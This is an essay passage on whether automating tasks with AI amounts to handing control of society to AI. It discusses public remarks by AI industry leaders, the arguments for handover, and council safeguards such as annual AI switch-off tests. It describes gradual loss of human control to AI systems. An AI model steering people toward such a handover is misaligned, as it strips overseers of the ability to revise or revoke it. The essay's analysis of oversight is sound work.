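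Mills also cited remarks by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei. In a February interview, Amodei favoured letting AI take over decisions on which lives and safety depend, once society had adapted. He had said that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries used them first, and had predicted that AI systems would lead research and give orders to humans. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. Mills noted that Amodei had also said people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even where they make worse decisions.

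An old Anthropic slide contained the words "utopia ruled by god in a box". Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* attributes the slide to Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders. In the article's fuller quotation, the words appear in brackets inside a question about the company's vision for a better world, so it isn't clear whether Kaplan was recommending the idea or joking about it.

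Amodei replied the same day, in a post that NDTV Profit reproduces, that it was absurd to claim he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that supporters of autocracy have always said it makes better and faster decisions than democracy, and that even if they were right, nobody should give up self-determination for efficiency. He thinks this applies "word for word" to government by AI. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company trains its AI, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

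Amodei said he had mixed views on automating particular tasks. He thinks automation will save many lives, but he would consider slowing some uses to give workers time to adapt, and limiting how far AI can build the next generation of AI without human supervision. He also thinks people will want to keep doing some things themselves even if AI does them better. He doesn't think any single authority should decide all this, and expects governments, companies and individual consumers each to decide some of it.

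Amodei's rivals had been saying similar things about control. Earlier in November, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that offering people a cure for cancer in return for "all agency and control and voice in the future" was a terrible sales pitch, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling products that automate just as much as Anthropic's. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, agreed with his criticism of the slogans, according to *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026).

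Amodei's charge seems largely fair. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, observes that the executives may be closer in practice than their rhetoric suggests, and all their companies sell AI that completes larger and larger tasks. But the charge applies to Anthropic too. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic, in its filing to sell shares, said that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its code in September and that each version speeds up work on the next. Amodei didn't say where he would limit that process. He answered the point about weapons by recalling that Anthropic had refused to let its current models run autonomous weapons. He didn't explain his remarks about turning over life-critical decisions and AI giving orders.

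Everyone in the argument had something to gain. Anthropic had gone public a week earlier, and a reputation for wanting to put machines in charge would have hurt its business. Altman and Wang compete with Anthropic and gain if the public fears it more than them. Ball leads an OpenAI team that studies how a free society can preserve individual rights and agency (Ball, 2026, *Introducing Intelligence Age*), so his essay helps his employer even though the views are his own. Employees who believe that handover is inevitable may find it easier to keep building the technology. None of this shows that anyone was insincere. Williams argues that Amodei's denial doesn't fit Amodei's own writing or what other Anthropic leaders have said, but Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has also disavowed handover (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Being Against Handoverism*).

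### Whether automated tasks can add up to a handover

Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks works well for a single decision. A car that drives itself to the address its passenger gave, for example, doesn't govern anyone. The distinction is less useful for a series of decisions. In the council's case, nobody ever proposed government by AI. Summarising files was a task, and so was recommending decisions. Drafting new criteria looked like one too, since councillors had the final vote.

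Some tasks are also part of governing. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who still pass the laws but ask AI which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law means. Amodei's exception for AI development suggests the same difficulty. He counts writing software from start to finish as a task, but wants limits when the software is the next AI, because people might then lose the ability to control what it becomes. So to tell whether a task is also part of governing, we have to know what depends on it as well as what the work consists of.

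Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) offer a better test in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* They argue that delegation alone doesn't disempower people, because they may still have effective decision rights, other options and institutions that can revise the arrangement, and that task automation becomes a handover as these disappear. The council kept its decision rights on paper but lost the officers who would have made them effective.

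Depending on a system that can't be given up is worrying when the system also judges what people should aim for. No modern town could give up electricity, but nobody thinks the power station governs the town, because it doesn't decide who gets a home. Driverless cars may become as hard to give up as electricity without any handover, as long as parliament still makes the traffic laws.

### The case for handing over anyway

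Supporters of handover have mostly spoken anonymously. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a large AI company who saw no alternative to handover once superintelligence arrives. He was more resigned to it than defending it, saying that it wasn't the outcome he preferred but was better than everyone dying.

Obsolete opposes handing control to AI but gives one of the clearest arguments for it. It grants that if robot surgeons were always better, it could become unethical to let people operate on each other when a robot was available. If the same became true in every field, and AI systems wanted what people want on careful reflection, leaving people in charge might be like letting an eight-year-old dock a cruise ship. It argues, however, that individuals choosing to hand over specific decisions is very different from a few technologists making that choice for everyone,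 permanently.

This is a good answer to companies that would impose a handover, but a supporter could propose holding a vote instead. The town in the previous section could then follow the AI for as long as it liked and keep the power to stop. The cruise ship example suggests an objection to keeping that power. If people have lost the skill to run things, stopping the AI would be like seizing the wheel in the middle of docking, and a wise town might prefer not to be able to do it. But this is a reason to take decisions back slowly, with practice, or to give them to a different system. It doesn't justify making it impossible to take them back, just as the eight-year-old's parents don't plan to keep making her decisions after she grows up.

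Mowshowitz is more pessimistic. He rejects handover, but thinks every proposed alternative is either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI at all. He quotes an OpenAI employee, known online as roon, who finds it easy to oppose handover in principle but observes that organisations end up giving more and more of themselves to AI whatever their original goal. If they are right, a town or a firm can't protect itself just by intending to stay in charge.

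### What could keep delegation revocable

Smith treats preserving judgement as a problem of institutional design. The council could begin by reserving some decisions for people, such as the housing criteria, the rules for appeals and the choice of system, preferably while it still has officers to advise it. An essay in Social Europe compares AI with performance-enhancing drugs, which help at once and do harm later, and recommends setting limits in advance. Reserving decisions preserves the town's authority over its aims, but not its ability to use that authority, because councillors who know nothing about housing will approve whatever draft they receive. Councillors would do better to debate whom the town should house first before asking the AI how many families each proposal would affect.

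The council could also make officers give reasons for following the AI as well as for departing from it. If a short reason takes five minutes, 10,000 of them take about 830 hours, a little over half of one officer's working year. Disagreeing would no longer take longer than agreeing, and each family would have someone able to explain the decision. Officers might copy the AI's reasons, so the council should sometimes hide these until the officer has written her own. Even a conscientious officer can't consider facts missing from the AI's summary, so the council could send each family the summary of its case before deciding and ask what the AI left out.

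Regular practice without the AI would preserve skill. If officers judged one claim in 20 from the full file, the 500 claims would take 1,500 hours a year, which is one officer's work and could be shared among five. Their verdicts shouldn't take effect automatically. If officers are right 70% of the time and the AI 99%, officers would make about 150 mistakes on those claims, compared with the AI's five. A second officer could review the disagreements. The council would also need to find out later how some of the families fared, because officers who learn only whether they matched the AI will get better at predicting the AI rather than at judging claims.

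Finally, the council could switch the AI off for one week a year to test whether it can do without it. Five officers working 30 hours each could decide 50 of the 190 or so claims that would arrive that week. The other families would wait an extra week, so the council should exempt emergencies. Councillors would learn how many officers they would need to take the work back, and could then hire more or knowingly accept the risk. The council should also keep its files in a form that a rival system can read, so that it can change suppliers, though it would still depend on AI. If it could adopt only one of these measures, the test would probably be the best choice, because it would show whether reserved powers and practice had preserved the council's ability to work without the AI. It would also address the dependency that sharply reduced people's sense of control in the experiment by Wuttke and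 colleagues.

These measures take time and money, so they suit councils, courts and hospitals better than firms with competitors. A firm that switched off its AI for a week would lose customers to one that didn't, unless the law required both to switch it off. Ball went further in his Harvard lecture in October. According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, he suggested clearer constraints on the power of AI systems, limiting knowledge about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry. The Salient objects that this would create a monopoly, presumably including Ball's employer. His proposals would keep people in charge, but very few of them, and the family with the refused claim would have no more say than before.

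Nobody could make states carry out even an annual test. Two rivals might agree to keep people in charge of their weapons, but each would need a way to check that the other was doing so. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people still have, for example by tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems. Governments would at least see from such figures that people were losing influence while they could still act together. But Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.
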